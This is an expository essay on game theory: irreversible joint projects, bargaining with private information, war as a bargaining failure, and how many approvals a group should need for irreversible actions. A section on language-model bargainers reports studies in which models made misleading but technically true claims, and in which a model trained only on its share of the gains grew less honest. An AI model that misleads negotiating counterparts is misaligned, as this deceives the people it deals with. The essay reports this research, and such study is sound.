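In *Joint Projects without Commitment*, Admati and Perry (1991) study partners who take turns contributing money to a shared project and cannot recover what they have paid. They find that the partners may leave the project unfinished even when it would be worth more than it costs. If the partners instead make pledges that fall due only when the total covers the cost, the outcome is efficient.

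Suppose a bridge costs 10 and is worth 8 to each of two towns. If each pledges 5 on condition that the other does too, each gains 3, and a town that withdrew its pledge would save 5 but lose a bridge worth 8. Now suppose the towns have to pay as they go, and the first has already paid 5. It cannot get that money back, so it would rather pay the remaining 5 than go without the bridge. This gives the second town a reason to hold back, which gives the first a reason not to start. Lockwood and Thomas report that in such cases, if neither partner would complete the project alone, neither contributes anything.

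Taking turns does not by itself cause the failure. In the linear version of Lockwood and Thomas's model, two patient sides that take turns can do almost as well as two that move at the same time. It matters more whether an unfinished project is useful. Suppose each unit of money spent on a flood wall gives each of two towns protection worth 0.6, until the wall reaches its full length. A town that pays for a unit loses 0.4, but the two towns together gain 0.2. With a discount factor of 0.9, each town can begin by paying 26% of its half of the cost and then make each payment 74% as large as the one before, which brings the wall close to its full length over time. If the discount factor is 2/3 or less, neither town pays anything.

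These results suggest two remedies. The partners can divide the project into parts that are useful on their own, or they can make all payments conditional on reaching the full amount. With conditional pledges, no town pays until the pledges reach that amount, so the group takes one irreversible step instead of many.

### Punishing a partner when change is costly

When steps cannot be undone, each side loses less if the other stops cooperating. In the example that starts at 0.40, if one side skips its step in the fifth period, it stays at 0.59 while its partner moves up to 0.62. The partner then gets 0.40 per period instead of 0.43. If both sides could lower their levels freely and one dropped from 1 to 0, the partner would get −0.5 per period until it could respond.

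But the same freedom would let them cooperate fully from the start. With δ = 0.8, a side that dropped from 1 to 0 would get 1 for one period and then nothing, because its partner would also drop to 0. Continuing to cooperate would give it 0.5 in every period, or 2.5 in total, so neither side would cheat. Both therefore do better when each can threaten to withdraw, with an average of 0.5 compared with 0.4 when cooperation is irreversible.

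Lockwood and Thomas also consider sides that can reduce their cooperation by a small percentage each period. This makes cheating more profitable and punishment more severe, and they find that the effect on punishment is stronger. If the sides are patient enough, any degree of reversibility lets them reach the efficient level immediately. But at a fixed discount factor, sides with only a little reversibility must still build up cooperation gradually. The finding assumes that each side sees exactly what the other did. If a side could mistake an accident for cheating, it might withdraw without cause, and protection against withdrawal would be worth more.

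Many actions lie between these extremes because a party can reverse them, but only at a loss. Lipman and Wang (2000), in *Switching Costs in Frequently Repeated Games*, add such a loss to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The players know how many rounds there will be. Without switching costs, they defect in every round. They defect in the last round because nobody can punish them afterwards, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round.

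Near the end of a game, a switching cost gives players a reason to keep doing what they are doing. It discourages cheating, but it also discourages the victim from responding. Lipman and Wang consider rounds short enough that the switching cost outweighs what a player could gain in one round. They prove that full cooperation is then an equilibrium if the incentive to punish is greater than the incentive to cheat, and that the players defect throughout if the incentive to cheat is greater. The table shows two games with a switching cost of 7.

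| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each player's payoff if both cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Each player's payoff if both defect | 1 | 1 |
| Payoffs of a lone defector and the victim | 4 and −1 | 5 and 0 |
| Gain per round from cheating a cooperator | 1 | 2 |
| Gain per round from answering defection with defection | 2 | 1 |
| Rounds left for unpunished cheating to cover the switching cost | 8 or more | 4 or more |
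| Rounds left for punishment to cover the switching cost | 4 or more | 8 or more |

In Game 1, whenever enough rounds remain for a player to gain from cheating, enough also remain for the victim to gain from punishing it. The players can therefore cooperate for all twenty rounds of a twenty-round game, although defecting throughout is also an equilibrium. In Game 2, when between four and seven rounds remain, a player can gain from cheating but the victim would not gain from responding. Both players foresee this, so cooperation unravels from that point back to the first round. The two games have the same switching cost and the same gain from mutual cooperation, and differ only in whether switching matters more to the cheater or to the victim.

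If there is no last round, the switching cost still matters when it is large compared with one round's payoff, even if it is tiny compared with the value of the whole relationship. Under the folk theorem, the standard result for such games, patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what they could secure alone. *Switching costs in infinitely repeated games* (Lipman and Wang, 2009) shows that costly changes reduce what a player can secure. In one of its games, two players get 3 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. When switching is free, a player can secure an average of 0.75 by choosing A at random a quarter of the time, because the other cannot predict when to mismatch. If every change is expensive, the player has to stick to one action, and the other can hold the player to 0 by choosing the opposite one.

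Switching costs can therefore make a player less willing to punish in one setting and less able to defend against punishment in another. Tsodikovich, Venel and Zseleva (2024), in *Folk theorems in repeated games with switching costs*, find that these costs harm a player in an endless game without discounting but can benefit the player if the game is finite or future payoffs are discounted. The costs can help a player commit, because a promise or threat to stay put is believable from someone who would lose by changing course.

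## Bargaining when each side knows only its own stakes

In Lockwood and Thomas's model, each partner knows what the other gives up by cooperating. Bargaining is harder without that knowledge. Suppose Ada owns a spare water right worth 2 to her. Ben values it at either 4 or 10, with equal probability, and only he knows which. Either way, a sale could benefit both. If Ada asks for 4, Ben always buys and she gains 2. If she asks for 10, he buys half the time and she gains 8 when he does, an average of 4. She therefore asks for 10, and half the time she keeps a right that is worth more to Ben than to her.

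When the water is worth only 4 to Ben, he would like to tell her so. But she has no reason to believe him, because he would say the same if it were worth 10, since the lower price would save him 6.

If a rule bound both of them to a price of 3, they would always trade, and their average total gain would rise from 4 to 5. Ada would oppose the rule because her gain would fall from 4 to 1. The rule works because everyone knows in advance that a sale is worthwhile, but in other bargains neither side can be sure of that, as is often the case.

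### A limit on every bargaining procedure

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, asked whether any procedure could produce a sale whenever the buyer values an object more than the seller does, and no sale otherwise. They proved that none can under these conditions:

- One seller owns a single indivisible object, and there is one buyer.
- Each knows their own value for it. The other knows only the range and the probabilities, and the two values are independent.
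- A value can fall anywhere in its range, and the two ranges overlap, so a sale may or may not be worthwhile.
- Both parties care only about their average gain, counted in money.
- Either can refuse to take part after learning their own value, and will do so if they expect to lose on average.
- No outsider adds money.
- Both play equilibrium strategies.

The theorem covers every possible procedure, including long exchanges of offers. For any procedure, one can imagine a coordinator who asks both parties for their values in confidence and then plays their equilibrium strategies for them. Neither party gains by lying to the coordinator, because a profitable lie would mean that the party's original strategy was not its best. It is therefore enough to study coordinators to whom both parties report honestly.

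Getting both sides to report honestly is expensive. Suppose each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If Ben's report affected the price, he could gain by understating his value slightly, because he would pay less in every sale that still went ahead and lose only sales that gained him almost nothing. Ada could overstate her value for the same reason. The coordinator can remove both temptations by charging Ben the value Ada reports and paying Ada the value Ben reports. But if the object is worth 0.8 to Ben and 0.6 to Ada, Ben pays 0.6 and Ada receives 0.8, so the coordinator has to supply the other 0.2.

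The shortfall always equals the whole gain from the sale, which averages 1/6 over all cases. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no other procedure can produce the same trades with a smaller average subsidy.

The impossibility result depends on its conditions. In one of their examples, the object is worth either 1 or 4 to the seller and either 0 or 3 to the buyer. A fixed price of 2 always gives the right result because nobody's value is close to that price. The impossibility returns if each value has even a small chance of falling anywhere between its two extremes. According to the textbook chapter *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, Preston McAfee showed in 1991 that the theorem can also fail when the parties can trade any quantity. It therefore applies more directly to the sale of a whole water right than to the sale of a few units of water.

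### How much the best procedure loses

Chatterjee and Samuelson studied a simple procedure in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*. Buyer and seller submit sealed offers. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade at the average of the two. When both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the game has an equilibrium in which

Ada asks for ⅔ × (her value) + ¼, and Ben bids ⅔ × (his value) + 1/12.

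Ben's bid is his best reply to Ada's asking prices, which are spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12. If Ben, whose value is v, raises his bid b a little, he gains some extra sales, each worth v − b to him. He also pays half of the increase in every sale that would have happened anyway, which is every case where Ada asks between 1/4 and b. The two effects balance when v − b = ½(b − ¼), and solving for b gives the formula above.

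They trade only if Ben's value exceeds Ada's by at least 1/4. With values of 0.8 and 0.6, Ben bids about 0.62 and Ada asks for 0.65, so they miss a sale worth 0.2. They miss 7 out of 16 worthwhile sales, but these are the least valuable. Their average gain is 9/64, about 84% of the 1/6 they would gain if they made every worthwhile sale. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no procedure does better in this case without a subsidy.

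The table compares this equilibrium with three other ways of setting the price. All figures are percentages of the gains from perfect trade.

| Who sets the price | Total gains | Ada | Ben | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, through sealed offers | 84 | 42 | 42 | – |
| A rule fixes it at ½ | 75 | 37.5 | 37.5 | – |
| Ada alone | 75 | 50 | 25 | – |
| A broker who keeps the difference | 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 |

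Final authority over the price benefits Ada, but Ben loses more than she gains. A broker who controls the only channel for trade does the most damage, because the broker's most profitable policy is to allow a sale only when the values differ by at least 1/2. The fixed price wastes more than sealed offers, but it leaves nothing to misreport. Sealed offers also have other equilibria, so the pair will reach 84% only if each expects the other to bid this way.

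### When both sides own a share

In Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, one side owns everything at the start. In *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987) proved that when partners own an asset jointly, it can always go to whoever values it most, without a subsidy, as long as no partner owns too large a share. As in the theorem, each partner's value for the asset is private. The result also assumes that all the values come from the same distribution.

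Suppose Ada and Ben own half each and submit sealed bids for the whole asset, and the higher bidder buys the other's half for half the average bid. In equilibrium, both bid ⅔ × (own value) + ⅙. A partner whose value is above 1/2 will probably buy and so bids below that value, while one whose value is below 1/2 will probably sell and so bids above it. Because both use the same formula, the partner with the higher value always bids more. If Ben's value is 0.8 and Ada's is 0.6, he bids 0.70, she bids 0.57, and he buys her half for about 0.32. That half was worth 0.30 to her and 0.40 to him. When Ada owned the whole asset, the same two values led to no deal.

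Dividing the claim weakens the motive to misreport because each partner may end up either buying or selling. A sole owner can only sell, so exaggerating the asset's value always pushes the price in her favour. A half-owner who exaggerates gets a better price if she sells but pays more if she buys.

To find out how uneven the shares can be, suppose a coordinator gives the asset to the partner who reports the higher value and pays the other partner that amount. Both then end up with something worth the higher of the two values, and neither can do better by lying. The payment averages 2/3, and the partners must cover it with entry fees. A partner with share r and value v expects (1 + v²)/2 from the procedure and gives up a share worth rv. The difference is smallest when v = r, where it equals (1 − r²)/2. This is the highest fee that the partner would accept whatever their value. The fees therefore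 cover the payment on average if

(1 − r₁²)/2 + (1 − r₂²)/2 ≥ 2/3, or r₁² + r₂² ≤ 2/3.

For two partners, this means that each must own between about 21% and 79%.

| Shares | Highest acceptable fees, in total | Surplus or shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.75 | +0.08 |
| 79% and 21% | 0.67 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.59 | −0.08 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.50 | −0.17 |

The last row is the case of a seller and a buyer, and the shortfall is the same 1/6 as before.

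This is the clearest formal case in which a group does better because nobody owns the whole. The partners still need definite shares, a procedure for buying each other out, and enough money to use it. The gains are also averages, so a partner can lose in a particular case. If the partners value the whole asset at 0.9 and 0.8, the second has to sell a half worth 0.40 to her for about 0.37. The theorem also concerns dividing one asset, not giving many parties a veto over a joint project.

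### Fights that both sides would rather avoid

Wars, strikes and lawsuits destroy some of what the parties are fighting over, so both sides could gain by agreeing on the likely result without fighting. James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that rational states may still fight because each has private information about its strength or resolve and a motive to misrepresent it. The explanation needs both, since states with no motive to misrepresent what they know could simply tell each other.

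Suppose two countries dispute a river worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning a war over it. Whoever wins, country B's losses from fighting would be 10. Country A's would be either 5 or 35, with equal probability, and only A knows which. A therefore expects either 45 or 15 from war, while B expects 40, so an even split would be better than war for both.

But suppose B can make a final offer. If B offers A 45, there is no war and B keeps 55. If B offers 15, it keeps 85 when A accepts and expects 40 when A fights, an average of 62.5. B makes the lower offer, and they go to war half the time. A could announce that war would damage it by only 5, but A would gain 30 if B believed that claim when it was false. To convince B, A has to do something it would avoid if war would damage it more, such as mobilising troops, and this can bring war closer.

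A rule requiring an even split would keep the peace in this example. But no rule can always prevent war if A's chance of winning is either 50% or 90%, only A knows which, and war costs it 5. A strong A would fight rather than accept less than 85, and a weak A would claim to be strong to get the same share. A settlement that always prevented war would therefore have to give A at least 85 in both cases. That would leave B with at most 15, and B would refuse because it expects 20 from fighting. Fearon's other main explanation for war is that the sides may not trust each other to keep a settlement, which is a problem of enforcement.

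### Agreeing before anyone knows who will gain

A half-owner bids less one-sidedly because she doesn't know whether she will buy or sell. The same ignorance can help countries agree on a treaty. Suppose two countries can clean up a shared river at a cost of 4 each. The clean-up will bring one of them a benefit of 12 and the other nothing, and a study next year will show which. If they sign now, each expects a net gain of ½ × 12 − 4 = 2. If they wait, the country that gains nothing will refuse to pay, even though the clean-up would bring the two a combined net gain of 4.

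Economists call this ignorance a veil of uncertainty. Na and Shin (1998) modelled three countries that negotiate an environmental treaty either before or after learning how much each will benefit, and found broader cooperation when they negotiate before. Charles Kolstad examined the idea for cross-border pollution. The veil matters less if the country that gains can compensate the other. In the example, a payment between 4 and 8 would save the treaty even after the study.

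Uncertainty helps countries agree only when it is about who will gain. Kolstad found in 2007 that uncertainty about the size of a benefit all countries share reduces the number of countries in a stable agreement. Uncertainty about where disaster begins, by contrast, hides how much restraint the group needs. The countries must also be equally ignorant, since one that already suspects it will gain nothing won't sign. Once the study is out, the losing country will want to leave, so the treaty has to bind it.

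Signing early can also commit the countries to an irreversible step that they would do better to delay. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the clean-up would help neither country. A firm promise to go ahead is then worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4 to each. They could instead sign a treaty now that requires the clean-up only if the study shows a benefit. That treaty is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to each. The countries would agree on who pays before either knows who will gain, but wait to act until they know whether the clean-up is useful.

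### Language models as bargainers

Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit applies to bargainers who play equilibrium strategies, which language models may not do. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations over consumer goods among five models released in 2025 or earlier. Each side had a secret limit price, and in a third of the negotiations no price suited both. When a worthwhile deal existed, the models closed one 86% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and its role. These rates are not comparable with those in the sealed-offer example, because the price ranges were different and the models could haggle for ten rounds.

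Tough bargaining did not always lead to fewer deals. When selling, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its own limit, then conceded quickly. It kept 77% of the gains as a seller and 47% as a buyer, and had the highest deal rate in both roles. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, but kept only 24% of the gains and closed the fewest deals. Pressure could also lead to bad deals. When no worthwhile deal existed and o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss 11.5% of the time.

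*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) covers a case where only one side has private information. A buyer who knew whether demand was high or low negotiated a quantity and a payment with a seller who did not. In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, nine models reached agreement 98.9% of the time and realised 95.4% of the possible gains. They took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. After discounting for delay at the rates stated in the prompts, only 66.2% of the possible gains remained, against 96.4% in equilibrium. A round between models takes seconds, so the real loss from delay could be much smaller. It is more worrying that the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest group never did.

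#### Honesty, credulity and training

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (*Used Car Salesbots?*, 2026) studied what models tell each other while they bargain. Five models traded groceries over up to six rounds of simultaneous offers and messages, and the researchers varied which side knew the other's limit price. At least 97.5% of negotiations ended in a deal under every condition. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the ranges of sellers' and buyers' limit prices never overlapped. For a kilogram of rice, for example, a seller's limit was between $1.20 and $2.10 and a buyer's was between $2.10 and $3.00, so a price of $2.10 would always have suited both.

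A language model scored the transcripts for honesty and credulity from 0 to 4. When one side knew both limits, its honesty averaged between 1.01 and 1.26, where 1 means misleading but technically true. The uninformed side's credulity averaged between 2.25 and 2.69, slightly above the neutral score of 2. The uninformed side still ended up with about 58% to 70% of the gains, although theory predicts an advantage for the informed side. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that uninformed models opened with ambitious offers and informed ones conceded towards them. The honesty scores are less certain than the prices because they came from a single judge, GPT-5.2, which was also one of the five bargainers.

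The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding it only for its own share of the gains and never for deception. As a buyer, it pushed prices down by about 45% of the available gains, and its honesty score fell by 0.35. As a seller, it pushed prices up by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method, and its honesty score fell by as much as 0.72. With one method, the average price exceeded the buyer's limit. When one trained model played both roles, it closed fewer deals, and total gains fell by up to 14% of the amount available.

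The form of the reward also affects how models bargain. Bergemann and colleagues first trained models to imitate recorded negotiations. This made a 14-billion-parameter model a tougher seller, but its deal rate against GPT-4.1 fell from 97.3% to 49.3%. Reinforcement learning then raised the deal rate to 99.0%, while the model's share of the gains fell back to about where it had started. The profit part of the reward was zero both for walking away and for accepting a loss, so training gave the model little reason to refuse a bad deal. After reinforcement learning, a smaller model sold at a loss to o3-mini in 6.5% of the cases with no worthwhile deal, up from 0.25% after imitation training.

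#### Telling the bargainers more

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested with ten models whether revealing all private information leads to better deals. In one setting, two agents exchanged goods, and in another, three buyers and three sellers submitted sealed prices in an auction. Under coarse disclosure, the agents exchanging goods learned only how the other ranked them, and those in the auction learned only how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked. Under full disclosure, the agents saw the exact figures. The table gives the percentage of possible gains that each group of identical models realised.

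| Setting and model | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of two goods, GPT-6 Sol | 97.7 | 90.8 |
| Exchange of two goods, Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1 | 85.6 |
| Auction, Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6 | 92.0 |
| Auction, Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6 | 64.1 |
| Auction, Grok 4.7 | 97.4 | 62.1 |

In the auctions, the procedure still matched the right buyers with the right sellers. But sellers asked for more when they knew how much room there was to bargain, and most buyers offered less, so bids no longer reached asking prices. Exact figures helped agents find good trades but also helped them demand a larger share. With only two goods, a ranking was usually enough to find the best exchange. With ten, good exchanges were harder to find, and full disclosure raised total gains for nine of the ten models.

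Full disclosure also affected how evenly the models shared the gains. When two copies of GPT-5.1 bargained over one item with a limit of four messages, disclosure raised the agreement rate from 70% to 93.3%. But the balance score for those agreements, where 1 is an equal split, fell from 0.84 to 0.24. With so few messages, whoever made the first offer could demand nearly everything.

The results also depended on who received the information. Erdogan and colleagues also gave it to a mediator, which proposed the exchange with the highest total gain that both agents would accept. With exact figures, the mediator came close to the maximum, whereas agents who negotiated directly in the same markets did better with rankings. The researchers supplied the true figures, but owners who had to report their own values to a mediator would again have a reason to misstate them.

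## How many parties must consent

Either Ada or Ben could stop the sale of the water right by refusing to trade. In larger groups, an action such as releasing a new organism into the wild affects every member, whether or not they approve. The group can let any one member act, require everyone to agree, or require k of its n members to agree.

Suppose five judges review proposals for irreversible actions. They all want to allow good actions and stop harmful ones, but each decides alone. Each judge approves a harmful action with probability 0.1 and a good one with probability 0.8, and their mistakes are independent. The last column of the table assumes that good and harmful proposals are equally common.

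| Approvals needed | Chance that a harmful action passes | Chance that a good action passes | Best rule if a harmful action loses this many times what a good one gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (any judge) | 0.41 | 0.9997 | 0.0005 to 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 0.993 | 0.02 to 0.7 |
| 3 (majority) | 0.0086 | 0.94 | 0.7 to 25 |
| 4 | 0.00046 | 0.74 | 25 to 910 |
| 5 (unanimity) | 0.00001 | 0.33 | 910 to 33,000 |

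To find the best rule, compare each one with the next strictest. Requiring k + 1 approvals instead of k changes the outcome only when exactly k judges approve. The stricter rule is therefore better if

loss ÷ gain > P(exactly k approve a good action) ÷ P(exactly k approve a harmful one) = 8ᵏ × (2/9)⁵⁻ᵏ.

Each approval multiplies the odds that the action is good by 0.8/0.1 = 8, and each rejection multiplies them by 0.2/0.9 = 2/9. With three approvals out of five, the combined factor is about 25, and with four it is about 910. If a harmful action does as much harm as a good one does good, a majority is best. If it does 100 times as much, the group should require four approvals, and if it does 1,000 times as much, all five.

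Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, derived this condition for groups of any size and showed that the best k rises as harmful proposals do more damage or become more common. They also compared two ways of reviewing proposals in sequence. In a hierarchy, each level reviews only what the level below has approved, so a proposal must be approved at every level. In a polyarchy, a proposal goes to another unit only if the last one rejected it, so one approval is enough. With the five judges, a harmful proposal takes an average of 1.1 reviews in a hierarchy and 4.1 in a polyarchy, while a good one takes 3.4 and 1.2. A committee always needs five reviews, but its members can work at the same time. A hierarchy must complete five reviews in sequence before it can approve anything, which is a serious drawback in an emergency.

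### The unilateralist's curse

When any one party can act alone, the most optimistic party decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call the excess of harmful actions the unilateralist's curse. In their model, each of N parties estimates an action's value with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If each party has probability p of wrongly judging a harmful action worthwhile, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. When the action's true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the error, this probability is 16% for one party, about 50% for four and 58% for five.

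Nobody in the model is selfish, and nobody's estimates are biased towards action. One historical example is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin reportedly expected little harm, but rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

Vetoes create the same problem in reverse, because the most pessimistic party decides. Bostrom and his co-authors cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. Requiring unanimity among the five judges stops about two thirds of good actions, even though each judge would approve 80% of them.

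A party can partly correct for the curse without consulting anyone. If any one of the five judges can act alone, a judge's decision matters only when the other four hold back. If they hold back because they think the action is harmful, it is about 51 times as likely to be harmful as good, even though this judge favours it. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum post, therefore argues that the curse does not affect all agents.

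Correcting for the curse is still much less effective than voting. Suppose losses and gains are equal, and each judge who favours an action goes ahead with a probability of 55%, the best probability for this rule. Good actions pass 94% of the time, as under majority voting, but harmful ones pass 25% of the time instead of less than 1%. Parties with numerical estimates can instead require a higher estimate before acting. Bostrom and colleagues find that when the true values of actions vary as much as the errors in estimating them, the best minimum estimate is 0.54 standard deviations for two parties and 1 for four.

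A majority vote comes close to the best possible result in their model, but they do not commit to it, and they leave open who should vote. If only those able to act can vote, the vote excludes anyone who never developed the ability because they thought the action harmful.

They also concede that much recognised progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, uses this concession against them. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that earlier societies may have been too deferential for other reasons, so that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of independent action. The table suggests another answer, since letting any judge act is best when a good action gains more than about 50 times what a harmful one loses. That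 condition may fit many publications and inventions, but it is a poor fit for actions that could permanently ruin something everyone depends on.

### When judges make the same mistakes

Requiring all five judges to consent reduces the chance of passing a harmful action to 1 in 100,000 only if their mistakes are independent. If the judges always reach the same verdict, every voting rule passes 10% of harmful actions and 80% of good ones, just as a single judge would.

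Even occasional shared errors remove most of the protection. Suppose the five judges usually decide independently, but in one case in ten they all rely on the same source and reach the same verdict, which is wrong as often as a single judge's would be.

| Approvals needed | Harmful action passes | Good action passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.018 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.0104 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.0100 | 0.37 |

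A harmful action now passes unanimously once in 100 cases, 1,000 times as often as before. Requiring a fifth approval stops almost no additional harmful actions and halves the number of good ones that pass. Unanimity is no longer the best rule, whatever the size of the loss. If a harmful action loses more than about 71 times what a good one gains, the group does better by approving nothing until it has a check that fails for different reasons.

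Several measurements suggest that language models would be far from independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On the second, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Models from the same company tended to make the same mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Using several of the best models may therefore give less protection than it seems to.

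Two later papers also found that different models tend to make similar errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Shared mistakes explain part of that gap, but the vote also counted weaker models equally. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human figures come from earlier research, so the forecasts may also have differed in difficulty.

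None of these figures can go directly into the judges' table. When judges can only approve or reject, two who are both wrong always agree, so the table needs to show how often they are wrong about the same case. Kim and his co-authors' agreement rates leave this out. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) includes it by taking all pairs of answers in which at least one model is wrong and calculating the share in which both are wrong in the same way. To set a voting rule for irreversible actions, a group would need a similar figure for its own judges and the kinds of action they review.

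Different models can also fail together because they see the same evidence. In Heng's experiment with a hidden event, a majority vote over five answers was right only a third of the time. Adding one judge with another source of information could help more than adding several who read the same file.

### Why judges may not vote honestly

So far, each judge has voted according to her own evidence. Sah and Stiglitz argue that this is always her best strategy if she is right more often than wrong about both good and harmful actions. However, they compare it only with voting against her evidence, and she could also approve every action regardless of her evidence.

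Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that unanimity can make this option attractive. Suppose that losses and gains are equal and one of the five judges thinks an action is harmful. Her vote matters only if the other four approve. If they vote honestly, their four favourable judgments and her unfavourable one make the action 910 times as likely to be good as harmful, so she should approve it. But if every judge reasons this way, their approvals carry no information.

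In equilibrium, a judge who thinks the action harmful still approves it with some probability m, which makes her indifferent between approving and rejecting:

(2/9) × [(0.8 + 0.2m) ÷ (0.1 + 0.9m)]⁴ = 1.

The first factor is her own evidence, and the second is the information in the other four judges' approvals, given that they also approve some actions against their evidence. The solution is m ≈ 0.59. Harmful actions then pass 9.9% of the time instead of 0.001%, and good ones pass 65% of the time. Majority voting does better, passing 0.86% of harmful actions and 94% of good ones. Under unanimity, adding judges lets more harmful actions pass, and with twenty judges the rate is 13%. Feddersen and Pesendorfer similarly find that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent defendant.

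Strategic voting matters less when the loss from a harmful action is much larger than the gain from a good one. At a ratio of 100 to 1, only about 0.02% of harmful actions pass under unanimity, and above 910 to 1 the judges vote honestly. In this example, honest voting is an equilibrium under any of the five rules exactly when that rule is the best one for the given losses and gains. Unanimity therefore fails mainly when a group uses it for decisions that don't need it.

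Discussion can also restore honest voting. If the judges reveal their findings before voting, and all want the same outcome, they can approve unanimously whenever at least three of them favour the action, so unanimity does as well as a majority. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) identifies conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium if jurors can communicate or if disagreement leads to a mistrial. Under those conditions, unanimity outperforms every other rule. But Feddersen told Chen, in *Judging the Jury Vote* (2002), that unanimity does not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

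In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six people faced a similar choice. Under unanimity, many voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence. Their votes matched the theory, but the groups' final decisions did not. Knowing how individuals vote is therefore not enough to predict how well a group will decide.

Discussion is less reliable when the parties want different things. *Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent*, by Li and Xu, studies a project that needs the agreement of two parties. One of them can test the project but may lie about the result. If several results would lead her to propose it, she will always report the most persuasive one, so the other party can trust only that she wants to go ahead. She does best with a test that tells her only whether to propose the project, and she may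 gain by choosing to learn less. If she needs several parties to agree, she has to design the test for whoever is least likely to accept.

### Many owners, each with a veto

A veto is most likely to cause deadlock when each party knows how an action would affect it but not how the action would affect the others. Mailath and Postlewaite proved in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (1990) that if everyone must agree, and the project's value to each party is private and independent of its value to the others, the chance of agreeing to a worthwhile project falls towards zero as the group grows. Like the two-party bargaining theorem, this result holds for every procedure the group could use.

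Suppose some towns can build a flood barrier at a cost of 2 per town. The barrier is worth either 1 or 4 to each town, with equal probability, and only that town knows which. No outsider contributes, and a town that would lose on average will refuse to take part. The table shows the probability that the barrier is worth building and the highest probability of building it under any procedure.

| Towns | Barrier is worth its cost | Highest possible chance of building it |
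|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 10 | 83% | 36% |
| 100 | 99.96% | 0.1% |

A town that values the barrier at 1 will pay at most 1 for it. With only two towns, a town that values it at 4 has good reason to admit this, because claiming 1 could prevent the barrier from being built. Among 100 towns, one town's claim almost never changes whether the barrier is built, so every town would claim 1, and together they would raise only half the cost.

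They can raise the full cost only by using a procedure that builds the barrier so rarely that a false claim might stop it. A town that claims 1 pays at most 1, and its treatment also limits what the procedure can charge a town worth 4, which could make the same claim. Allowing for this costs the budget another 3, so each claim of 1 counts as −2 and each claim of 4 as +4. If h is the average share of towns claiming 4 when the barrier goes ahead, the budget balances only if

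4h − 2(1 − h) ≥ 2, or h ≥ 2/3.

On average, only half the towns value the barrier at 4, and in a large group the share is very unlikely to be far from half. The barrier would be worth building if just over a third of the towns valued it at 4.

### Limiting the cost of a veto

Compensation can win over parties that would otherwise lose, but only if someone can pay for it. With 100 towns, a grant of 1 per town would close the gap, because every town could then pay 1 and none would refuse. If the group can see what each town stands to lose, it can compensate that town's loss without rewarding false claims.

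A lower threshold removes the need for a grant but lets the group impose losses on some of its members. If each town pays 2 when the barrier is built, it will vote in favor only if the barrier is worth 4 to it. With a threshold of 34 approvals out of 100, the towns would therefore build the barrier exactly when it is worth its cost. But up to 66 towns might have to pay 2 for something worth 1 to them. *The Axiom of Consent* (Farzulla, 2026) gives parties with more at stake a larger share of the vote and treats any threshold below unanimity as a departure from full consent. Weighted voting could protect a town that faces ruin, provided the group can measure stakes without relying on each town's own claim.

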